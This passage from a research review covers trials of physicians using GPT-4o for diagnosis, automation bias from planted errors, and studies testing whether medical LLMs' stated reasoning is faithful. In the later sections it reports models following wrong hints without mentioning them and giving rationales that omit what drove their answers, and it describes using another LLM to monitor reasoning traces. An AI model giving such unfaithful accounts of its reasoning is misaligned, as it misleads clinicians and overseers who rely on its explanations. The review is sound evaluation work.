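Goh and colleagues suggested that training might help physicians use a chatbot more effectively. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), and colleagues have since run two randomised trials in Pakistan with physicians who had taken a course in using LLMs. The first compared physicians with and without access to GPT-4o. In the second, every physician could consult GPT-4o's advice, but the researchers had planted errors in some of it.

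### The effect of access

The first trial appeared in *Nature Health* in February 2026. According to its preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 licensed physicians took part between December 2024 and May 2025, and 58 finished. After the course, the researchers randomly assigned them to use either GPT-4o and conventional resources or conventional resources alone. Everyone had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. The scoring grid that Akhtar et al. (2025) registered in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* has the same parts as the American one.

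Physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for the control group. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took a little over ten minutes per case. GPT-4o alone scored about 83%, which was 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it (5.5 to 17.5). In Vaccaro and colleagues' terms, the physicians' use of GPT-4o showed large augmentation without synergy.

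The table compares this trial with the two American diagnosis trials. The last column shows the assisted physicians' gain over the control group as a share of the model's lead over that group. The 2024 figures are medians and the others are means.

| Trial | Conventional resources | Assisted physicians | Model alone | Share of the lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
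| First-opinion trial, model first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, Pakistan | 43% | 71% | about 83% | 71% |

The shares are rough because each is a ratio of two uncertain differences. Still, the Pakistani physicians evidently used much more of what the model offered than the American physicians did in 2024.

LUMS reports that physicians outscored GPT-4o in 31% of cases, and Qazi attributes this to red flags and contextual factors that the model seems to have missed. If so, physicians contribute something on a recognisable kind of case. But scores vary so much from case to case that the weaker side will often come out ahead by chance. If the model's lead averaged 11.5 points and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 23 points (an assumed but plausible figure), physicians would outscore it in 31% of cases without any special strength. A firmer test would pick out the cases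 with red flags beforehand and check whether physicians beat the model on those.

### Why the baseline was so low

The control group scored about 30 points lower than physicians with conventional resources in the American trials. Most of this gap probably comes from the physicians or from how fully they filled in the grid. Harder cases or stricter graders should have lowered the model's score too, but GPT-4o's 83% is only 4 to 9 points below what GPT-4 scored in the American trials. This comparison is imperfect, because the models and prompts differed and a strict grader may take more points off a short human answer than off a long one from a model. Lack of time is unlikely to explain the gap, since the control group averaged 635 seconds per case, longer than the American control group's median of 565.

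Nearly all the American physicians worked in internal medicine, while the Pakistani trial was open to medical doctors in general, including surgeons. LUMS describes Pakistan's health system as having too few specialists and heavy patient loads.

A low baseline leaves more room for improvement. The share of cases that only the model gets right (*b* in the earlier arithmetic) was probably large, so even a moderate RAIR would produce a big gain. The RaDaR trial, which also had a low baseline, found a similarly large gain. The assisted physicians in Pakistan still scored slightly lower than the American control group. Their gain is therefore a poor guide to what American internists would get from the same tool, though it may be a reasonable one for places with similar shortages. Qazi expects the findings to apply there, but says that other researchers need to repeat the trial with other models.

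### Planting errors in the advice

The second trial ran from June to August 2025 and appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026. Its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

The physicians had 75 minutes for six vignettes, each accompanied by GPT-4o's recommendations. The 22 physicians in the control group saw the recommendations unmodified. For the other 22, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes. The trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, specifies errors that are subtle and clinically significant but that a trained doctor should be able to identify. The researchers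 randomized the order of the cases so that nobody could detect a pattern.

Reading the advice was optional, and physicians in both groups could also use conventional resources. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest from the journal's publisher, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

The control group's mean diagnostic reasoning score was 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for the group that received flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (8.3 to 19.7). Top-choice accuracy, which counts only the diagnosis the physician considered most likely, was 90.5% in the control group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

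The reasoning score here may not be comparable with the scores in the earlier trials. The grid in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) gives two points for the top diagnosis, as in the American trials, but the grid in the ClinicalTrials.gov record, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, gives 18 points for it and one point for most other items. If each candidate diagnosis can earn one point for the findings in its favour and one for those against, the maximum is 30. A physician who named the wrong disease but did everything else perfectly would then score 40%, compared with 89% on the American grid.

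The researchers last updated that record six days after the trial ended, so the record does not show that they chose the heavier weighting in advance. Top-choice accuracy does not depend on the weighting, so it is the safer figure to compare with other studies.

### What the average implies for the flawed cases

Three of the six recommendations were the same in both groups, so the average difference across all six cases understates the effect of an error. If physicians in both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the three flawed ones would be twice the average. The adjusted gap would then be 28 points instead of 14, with an interval of about 17 to 39, and the gap in top-choice accuracy would be about 37 points instead of 18.3.

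The table shows this calculation for both the unadjusted and adjusted differences, which gives a range. The calculation assumes that the six vignettes were about equally difficult and that physicians completed equal numbers of each kind.

| | Control group | Group with flawed advice, all six cases | Implied for the three flawed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 57% to 62% |
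| Top-choice accuracy | 90.5% | 76.1% | 54% to 62% |

The physicians still chose the right diagnosis in more than half of the cases with flawed advice, but with correct advice they would have done so in about nine out of ten.

The published standard deviations of case scores, 19.7 points in the control group and 30.5 in the other, allow a rough check. If the unaltered cases varied as much as the control group's, the flawed ones must have had a standard deviation of about 35. That is very wide for scores averaging around 60%, and suggests that many answers were either nearly perfect or very poor. This could happen if some physicians rejected the errors and others adopted them completely, or if almost everyone accepted one of the three errors and almost nobody accepted the other two. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for predicting how physicians would respond to a different error,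 because the trial planted only three.

The errors probably lowered scores by more than 28 points among those who read the advice, because the 30% or so who never consulted it could not have been affected. If the whole fall came from the other 70%, their scores on flawed cases fell by about 40 points.

However, the assumption about the unaltered cases could be wrong, because a physician who caught an error in the second vignette might have rejected good advice in the third. Some of the loss would then come from excessive suspicion, and the planted errors would have done less direct damage than the table suggests.

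### Automation bias or simply wrong information

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors lowered performance by inducing automation bias. They had registered this interpretation in advance by defining the gap between the groups as the measure of automation bias.

However, the result does not necessarily show automation bias, because wrong information can harm reasoning whatever its source. Suppose the advice in the cholesterol embolism case is that heparin has caused internal bleeding, based on the back pain and anaemia. One physician accepts this at once because it comes from ChatGPT. Another is persuaded after checking a reference work and confirming that heparin can cause such bleeding. A third is persuaded by the same advice from a respected colleague. All three write down the wrong diagnosis, but only the first clearly shows automation bias. The trial's scores would not distinguish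 the first physician from the second, and no group in the trial received the wrong advice from a colleague.

To separate the two interpretations, researchers would have to give two groups the same wrong advice, telling one that it came from an LLM and the other that it came from a human specialist. If physicians follow the advice more often when they think a machine wrote it, they are deferring to machines in particular. If they follow it equally often, the harm comes from the wrong information. Researchers would also need to vary the label on correct advice, since a label might make physicians more willing to accept any advice, right or wrong.

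An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues made a similar comparison. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), people had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice significantly lowered accuracy under either label. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a more recent randomised study of internal medicine faculty, in which physicians adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the source was an AI or a human specialist. Both results suggest that the AI label itself does not cause the loss of accuracy.

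These studies count against automation bias if the term means trusting a machine more than a person. But it can also mean failing to check a machine's output, and the studies leave open whether physicians check AI advice enough. People may check human and machine advice equally little, which would still be automation bias under the second definition.

Experiments that change only the label, such as that of Gaube and colleagues, also cannot detect any effect of the fluent, confident prose that an LLM produces. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that such prose could plausibly make automation bias more likely, but that this has not been directly tested. Presentation can matter, since Chanda and colleagues found that resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35% when the advice carried a supporting citation. An experiment could test the effect of fluency by combining both kinds of text with both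 labels, so that some physicians read a specialist's note labelled as an LLM's and others read an LLM's reply labelled as a specialist's.

### The missing group without advice

The trial also had no group working without AI advice. Its 14-point gap is between physicians given flawed advice and those given correct advice, so it includes the lost benefit of a correct suggestion as well as any harm from an incorrect one.

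Suppose physicians working alone would have named the right disease in 60% of the flawed cases. Correct advice then raised that to 90%, and wrong advice barely changed it. If they would have been right in 80% of the cases alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 20 points. The published averages fit both accounts. The 60% figure is plausible given how poorly physicians in the first trial did without GPT-4o, though the cases and scoring may differ too much for a direct comparison. The talk abstract *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026) describes the 14-point drop as relative to unassisted physicians, but the control group had GPT-4o's unmodified recommendations.

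Studies with an unaided baseline show that wrong advice can make clinicians perform worse than they would alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites another study, in which incorrect prompts from detection software made readers of scans miss cancers they had spotted unaided.

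Recording each physician's first answer is another way to obtain a baseline. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did this with pathology experts, who judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so the AI's advice led experts away from a correct judgement in about 7% of all assessments. This percentage is not the complement of RSR, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or already agreed with the expert. Time pressure did not change how often experts gave up a right answer, but the resulting errors were larger.

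These 38 reversals are better evidence of harm than a difference between two groups given different advice. But they don't show why the experts switched, and a human colleague's opinion might have had the same effect.

Experience only partly protects physicians from wrong AI suggestions. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system before the wrong suggestions appeared.

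### Matching scrutiny to relative performance

Physicians should check a model's advice closely when they are better than the model at the task. When they are worse, overriding the advice may do more harm than good.

Close scrutiny of a model's advice can help in one setting and hurt in another. Suppose it raises a physician's RSR from 50% to 80%, because the physician catches more of the model's errors, but lowers RAIR from 80% to 60%, because the physician also rejects more good advice.

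| Per 100 cases | Model much better | Physician much better |
|---|---|---|
| Only the physician is right at first | 2 | 25 |
| Only the model is right | 17 | 5 |
| Right answers saved by scrutiny | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| Right answers lost through scrutiny | 3.4 | 1 |
| Net effect | −2.8 | +6.5 |

In the Pakistani trial, the researchers planted errors in half of the recommendations that one group received, so suspicion helped those physicians far more than it would with a model that is usually right. If a model were wrong in one case in ten and physicians reacted to its errors as they did in the trial, their top-choice accuracy would be only 3 or 4 percentage points lower than with error-free advice. The loss could be greater, because physicians who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

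To decide how closely to check a model's answer based on which of them performs better, a physician would have to know how they compare on that kind of case. An average over six vignettes does not show this. The red flags and contextual factors that Qazi noticed in the first trial suggest where physicians might do better than the model, but nobody has yet shown that physicians can recognise such cases in time to adjust how closely they check.

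Qazi's group also tested telling physicians how accurate the model is likely to be. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians diagnosed six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the advice to both groups contained errors in three of the six vignettes. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings came from three LLMs of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

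This is the most direct evidence that physicians can adjust their scrutiny from case to case when they have a usable signal. But the cues reflected only the model's accuracy. The right amount of scrutiny also depends on the physician's own accuracy, so a specialist and a new graduate should respond differently to the same amber light. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other LLMs to catch, because the researchers inserted them and the models had no tendency to make them. When a model makes a mistake of its own, others trained on similar text may well make it too, and the light could be green for a wrong answer.

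### What the training achieved

All the physicians in both trials had taken the training, so neither trial measures the training's effect. The first measures how access to GPT-4o affects trained physicians, and the second measures how planted errors affect them.

The results are compatible with the course halving the damage from the planted errors or doing nothing, but people have drawn opposite conclusions about its effect. Qazi credits an AI-literacy intervention with the 27.5-point improvement, though the control group had taken the same course. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's newsletter, cites the second trial as finding that training made no difference to automation bias.

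The second trial shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of instruction, including practice in evaluating output, so a hospital could not rely on such a course as its only safeguard. Ashoo also cites a study of junior clinicians who detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. The trained physicians in Pakistan seem to have done much better, but the tasks were too different to attribute this to the course. Spotting a false statement in a text is harder than reaching the right diagnosis, which a physician can do without noticing the error.

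Training may not explain all of the gap between the 27.5-point gain in Pakistan and the 2-point gain in the 2024 American trial, where physicians had no training. The two trials also differed in the model, the year and, most importantly, the baseline, any of which could account for much of the gap. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to randomise both training and access to the model, so that some physicians have both, some have only one and some have neither. The benefit of training would then be how much more access helped trained physicians than untrained ones.

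Peking University Third Hospital has registered a trial with rural physicians that comes closer to this. According to Tundra Space's *Large Language Model Assistance for Clinical Decision-Making Among Rural Physicians*, it will test whether LLM access and training in LLM use improve decisions compared with conventional ways of finding information. It had not begun recruiting when the entry was published. Physicians could score higher overall after training only because they accept more of the model's advice, good and bad. To find out whether a course teaches them to tell good advice from bad, researchers would also have to include cases where the model is wrong and record each physician's judgment before showing them its answer.

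## Whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer

Physicians trying to catch a wrong recommendation will usually look for a mistake in the model's rationale. This works best if the rationale is faithful, meaning that it gives the reasons that produced the answer. Since the text alone doesn't show whether it is faithful, researchers change the question and see whether the answer changes as the rationale implies. In ablation tests, they delete a finding that the model cited and ask again. In hint tests, they add a suggested answer to the question and check whether the rationale mentions it.

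Most of these experiments use MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A change of answer is easy to detect because the options are fixed.

### Deleting the findings a model cites

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again, counting a step as causal if the answer changed. Only 10% to 12% of steps were causal by this measure.

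Afolabi and colleagues add that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, which they regard as a likely sign of unfaithful reasons. But they are comparing percentages of groups that differ greatly in size. For ChatGPT-5, deletions corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones, but the model had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones. On average, a deletion therefore corrected two or three answers and spoiled about five. All three models became somewhat less accurate on average, as one would expect if the deleted findings were useful.

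Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models with 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five. The researchers removed each concept from the question in turn and calculated a causal faithfulness score:

score = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) ÷ (all cited concepts).

Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The task is to choose the most likely further finding. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone and gave as its reason that the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can affect the face, the heart and the parathyroid glands.

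| Concept the model cited | Answer after its removal | Counted as causal |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual physical features (jaw and palate) | Unchanged | No |
| Heart defect | Changed to a sign of blocked bowel | Yes |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed | Yes |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 0.60. But only the first three concepts are findings. The other two are DiGeorge syndrome, which is the model's own conclusion, and hypoparathyroidism, which is another name for the answer it chose. Bolla and colleagues don't explain what they deleted from the question for these two. The score would be 0.33 if only the findings were counted.

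Across all six models, 23.3% of cited concepts were causally necessary in this sense. The average score was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

### When findings back each other up

Both studies assume that deleting a finding will change the answer if the finding influenced it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), a paper on interpreting neural networks, uses a well-known example from philosophy to show why this can fail. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. If one rock is removed, the other still breaks the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time would show no effect from either.

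Diagnoses often rest on redundant evidence. A model might answer "coeliac disease" whenever a case includes at least two of four findings: diarrhoea, iron-deficiency anaemia, a late first period and weight loss. If its rationale lists exactly the findings it counted, the rationale is completely faithful. When a patient has all four findings, deleting any one leaves three, so the answer stays the same and the score is 0. When a patient has only two, deleting either changes the answer and the score is 1. The model used the findings in the same way both times, and the scores differ only because the first patient had more findings than the model needed.

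The sample prompt that Afolabi and colleagues published has this problem. It describes a six-month-old boy with Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. The researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", among other quotations, but the next sentence still mentions that he has been hospitalized several times for bacterial infections. The question also mentions his silver hair and the large vacuoles in his white blood cells, which are much more specific clues. An unchanged answer would therefore reveal very little about whether the model had used the infections.

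*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) states the objection in general terms. If a model has *k* independent lines of reasoning, each sufficient for the answer, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them. The model's stated reasons will therefore seem to have little effect on its answer even if it used every one. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, raise the same objection to the study by Afolabi and colleagues. Afolabi and colleagues call their 10% a lower bound on causal influence, and Bolla and colleagues also acknowledge that a deletion can leave redundant cues in place.

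Redundancy could also explain why correct answers had lower scores. When an exam question is easy, it is partly because several findings point to the same disease, and models get more of the easy questions right. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, the model MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.035 on questions that most of the models answered correctly and 0.382 on the hardest ones. Outside medicine, *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) found more redundancy in models' reasoning on easy examples (0.58) than on hard ones (0.34).

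The higher scores for wrong answers may have another cause. A model that is unsure may change its answer after any edit, or even when it is asked the same question again. Bolla and colleagues asked every question ten times and found that the less consistent a model's answers were, the higher its faithfulness score. On the questions where MedGemma's answers varied most, its score was 0.90. Some of that score is probably random variation that the test counted as faithfulness. Researchers could correct for this by measuring how often the answer changes when they delete nothing, or delete a detail the model never cited.

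Deleting several findings at once would account for redundancy more directly. If a model relied on the four findings it cited, removing all four should change its answer more often than removing four it did not cite. All three research groups that ran deletion tests on medical questions suggest deleting several items at once as a next step, but none has reported doing so. Without such a test, the low percentages show only that removing any one stated reason usually leaves a model's answer unchanged. The model may still have used those reasons.

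### A more careful way to measure influence

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 MedQA questions about patients. They had GPT-4o list the distinct pieces of information in each question, about ten on average, and rewrite the question once for each piece, leaving that piece out rather than blacking out words. They then collected 50 responses to every version. This let them detect, for example, a finding that lowered the share of "coeliac disease" answers from 95% to 80%, which a single rerun would usually miss.

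For each piece of information, they estimated its causal effect on the model's answers and how often the model's explanations imply that it influenced the answer. They measured the causal effect as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's answers with and without the information, which is zero when the two mixes of answers are the same and grows as they diverge. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two quantities. A score of 1 means the explanations cite information in proportion to its effect, and 0 means there is no relation.

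GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The intervals are wide (Claude's runs from 0.01 to 0.59), so the ranking is uncertain. Still, the explanations of all three models seem to have been partly informative but well short of faithful.

In one question, a 19-year-old woman has collapsed at cheerleading practice. She has a low pulse and blood pressure, is alert and oriented on arrival, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The task is to identify the best long-term treatment. Claude's explanations almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, but these had small effects on its answers (0.07 and 0.10). Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect (0.32), and none of the explanations mentioned it.

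Redundancy can't easily account for this omission. It can explain why a finding that the model cites seems to have no effect, but here the model left out a finding that did have an effect. However, this is only one question, and the interval for Claude's faithfulness score on it runs from −0.75 to 0.22. Matton and colleagues also found errors in 10% of the 50 rewritten medical questions they checked. They warn that a model may infer a deleted fact from related ones that remain, which would make the deleted fact's measured effect too small.

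### Changing the reasoning or the question

Another approach is to alter the model's reasoning instead of the question. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They cut a chain-of-thought explanation short, deleted a step or replaced a decisive word, then had the model continue from the altered text to an answer. For 11 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points.

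The redundancy objection applies here too, because the model still had the whole question and could solve it from scratch. But the researchers also asked nine of the models to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the median difference in accuracy was only 0.4 points. Writing out the reasoning seems to have contributed little to these fairly small models' answers on exam questions, though this may not hold for larger models or harder cases.

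Xu, Gao and colleagues also edited the questions, for example by changing "mild" to "severe" or "reports fever" to "does not report fever". In 72.9% of cases, the model neither mentioned the new detail nor changed its answer. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of the edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. Not mentioning the new detail can also be reasonable, since a physician who notices that a patient is older than expected need not say so if it makes no difference.

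But some of the rationales were clearly about the wrong case. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug.

### Adding a hint

For the hint test, Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the same 100 questions and asked the models for two to four sentences of reasoning. When the hint was right, the models followed it almost every time. The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

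| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The researchers searched the rationales for set phrases such as "the hint suggests", so they may have missed a few subtler mentions. Claude mentioned the hint more often than the other models did but was no harder to mislead. It followed the hint about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint.

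The redundancy objection does not apply to the wrong-hint results. Without the hint, the findings in the question usually led the model to a different answer. When the researchers added a one-line hint, the model switched to the suggested answer in 72% to 82% of cases. The hint must have caused nearly all of these switches, because random variation would not favor the suggested answer so consistently. A rationale that gives only medical reasons for the new answer therefore omits a decisive cause. If a rationale doesn't mention a right hint, that is much weaker evidence of such an omission, because the models would have answered about nine in ten of those questions correctly anyway.

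The same study shows that models don't follow every irrelevant cue. When the researchers gave the models three example questions whose correct answer was always B, the models wrongly chose B on the next question only 1% or 2% of the time.

A blunt hint in an exam question is artificial, but real prompts also contain suggestions, from a physician's first answer, a colleague's note, or an old error copied forward in the patient's record. A physician's first answer can pull a model away from the right diagnosis. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared two ways of misleading a model on 8,627 medical questions. One was a fabricated clinical claim supporting a wrong option, and the other was a bare statement that this option was correct.

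The bare statement misled all three models tested more often than the fabricated claim did. GPT-5.4, the newest, chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the bare statement and 21% of the time after the fabricated claim. The effect also depended on the statement's supposed source. Attributing it to an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while attributing it to the patient raised the rate by only 4. A physician's opinion is presumably closer to a statement from an authority than to one from the patient.

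The bare statement was also harder for a reader to detect. In a subset of 1,153 questions, GPT-5.4's visible responses omitted it 87% of the time, compared with 52% for the fabricated claim. Of the responses that omitted the bare statement, 61% adopted the wrong answer, so GPT-5.4 followed the statement without mentioning it in about 53% of all responses to it (0.87 × 0.61).

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before the response that users see. Linzmayer and Elhadad could read the traces of two models, and those traces mentioned the misleading text in 81% to 98% of cases. The researchers also had another LLM look for signs that something outside the clinical evidence had influenced the answer. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught up to 78% of the misled answers when it read the traces, but at most 32% when it read the responses. The 78% is probably an overestimate, because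 the researchers developed the LLM's instructions on the same data. Physicians who use the leading commercial models get only the response, because the companies withhold the full trace.

Researchers disagree about what it means when a model's rationale doesn't mention a hint that influenced its answer. The hint might lead the model to look for evidence for the suggested option, and the evidence it finds might then change its answer. The rationale would then report that evidence correctly but omit the hint that prompted the search. To study how a hint affects the answer, Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which a small model had adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the misleading text that suggested it. They cut each trace at several points, attached the part before each cut to the original question without the misleading text, and had the model complete the trace.

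With fabricated claims, the first third of the trace was typically enough to make the wrong answer at least as likely as not, whereas with bare statements it took almost three quarters. The fabricated claims therefore seem to have shaped the reasoning, while the bare statements mostly took effect near the conclusion. A trace with a bare statement thus looks more like a rationale overridden by someone else's answer. However, the researchers did not compare these traces with ordinary ones, in which models may also settle on an answer late.

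### A report of causes or an argument to check

A physician can read a model's rationale as a report of what caused its answer or as an argument to check against the patient's findings. If the rationale is "the anaemia and the late first period suggest coeliac disease", a physician who reads it as a report supposedly learns that these findings influenced the model's answer. Read as an argument, it is a claim that coeliac disease would explain both findings, and the physician can check whether the patient has them and whether the disease causes them.

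The first way of reading mostly fails if explanations are unfaithful. A faithful report would help a physician predict what the model will do with a similar patient, or whether it would change its answer if the laboratory corrected a result. It would also show whether the model had reached its diagnosis independently or had repeated somebody's suggestion. In another question from Matton and colleagues, Claude had to identify the drug most likely to have caused the condition of a confused man with a body temperature of 32 °C, who had spent the night in an apartment with the windows open. The cold apartment influenced Claude's answers far more than anything else in the case, but only 16% of its explanations cited it. A physician who took the other 84% at face value would not expect a different answer for a similar patient whose notes omitted the apartment.

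If the rationale serves as an argument for the answer, its origin matters less. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that for a single decision, being able to verify the answer matters more than whether the explanation is faithful. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the reasoning a model expresses, which graders can score from the text, from the process behind it, which researchers need experiments to study. Xu, Gao and colleagues point out that a rationale may help a reader check the answer even if it had no influence on that answer.

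In a case from Matton and colleagues, a 62-year-old man has chest pain, sweating and nausea, and imaging shows a heart attack in the rear third of the wall between the ventricles. The question asks which artery is blocked. Claude's explanations always cited the imaging and seldom the symptoms, yet removing the symptoms changed its answers more than removing the imaging did. The explanations are therefore misleading as reports of what influenced the answers, but they make the argument a cardiologist would want, because the location of the damage indicates the artery, while chest pain and sweating can occur whichever artery is blocked.

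This reading also changes how to interpret the deletion tests. If removing any one finding leaves the diagnosis unchanged, the faithfulness score is lower, but the argument for the diagnosis is stronger, because a physician can be less worried that a single laboratory error produced it.

### What an unfaithful argument can leave out

No further fact can overturn the conclusion of a valid mathematical proof, but a diagnosis can be wrong even when every reason given for it is true, because the rationale may omit a finding that points to another disease. In the cholesterol embolism case, the heparin, the back pain and the anaemia all fit internal bleeding, but a rationale that cites only these leaves out the angioplasty and the failing kidneys.

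An unfaithful explanation can be a poor argument for the answer as well as a false account of how the model reached it. A model that has taken its answer from a hint still has to write reasons for it, and the easiest reasons to write are the findings that fit. In one prompt published by Afolabi and colleagues, the hint for the boy with Chediak-Higashi syndrome names a different immune disorder, leukocyte adhesion deficiency. A model defending that answer could truthfully write that repeated bacterial infections suggest a defect in the white blood cells, but it would probably have to leave out the silver hair, which fits only the correct diagnosis. An immunologist would notice the omission at once, but a physician who has never seen either disease might not.

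A rationale's value as a check depends on how often wrong answers come with reasons that look sound. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its reasons seem sound to the physician in 76 of those 80. If they also seem sound in 8 of the 20 wrong cases, an answer with sound-looking reasons has a 90% chance of being right (76 out of 84). If they seem sound in 18 of the 20, the chance is 81% (76 out of 94), barely above the 80% before the physician read them. The physician may well feel more confident either way.

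None of the hint or deletion studies measured this rate, because none had physicians judge the rationales that models wrote for wrong answers. The nearest evidence is a small exercise in which Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians rate the three models' replies to 30 questions from a medical forum. On a five-point scale, average ratings ranged from 3.49 to 4.03 for medical accuracy, but only from 4.02 to 4.10 for logical consistency. A reply can evidently be logically consistent without being accurate, so consistency alone is a poor way to screen out inaccurate replies.

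A model's agreement with a colleague's suspicion can also look independent when the suspicion was in the prompt but the rationale leaves it out, as in the second opinions that repeated a physician's own mistake. Checking the findings cited in the rationale does not correct this, because they may all be accurate. The physician would have to know what else was in the prompt, which is easy for someone who typed it but harder when software adds notes from the patient's record.

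Agreement between models carries a similar risk. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 0.09, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. These different reasons are weak evidence that the models reached the answer separately, so they add little reassurance about the diagnosis. Even a single model's lists overlapped by only 0.03 to 0.14 when it answered the same question repeatedly. Some of the low overlap may also come from different wording for the same concept.

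A physician can guard against omissions by checking the case for findings missing from the rationale and asking whether the diagnosis explains them. This works whether or not the rationale is faithful, but it takes time, requires knowing which omitted findings matter, and, when done thoroughly, is close to making the diagnosis from scratch.

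## Which form of explanation helps radiologists catch errors

Researchers use deletion and hint tests to examine a model's rationale without asking anyone to act on it. In other experiments, they gave clinicians explanations that varied in form or quality and recorded which diagnoses the clinicians accepted. Most used medical images, so the clinicians could check at least part of an explanation against the image.

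### Early evidence that explanations increase agreement

In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) had GPT-3.5 explain why patients' complaints fitted the diagnoses in their records. Three doctors each judged whether roughly 475 of these diagnoses were reasonable hypotheses, first with the explanations and later without them. With the explanations, the first doctor accepted 426 diagnoses instead of 399, the second 397 instead of 378, and the third 455 instead of 414.

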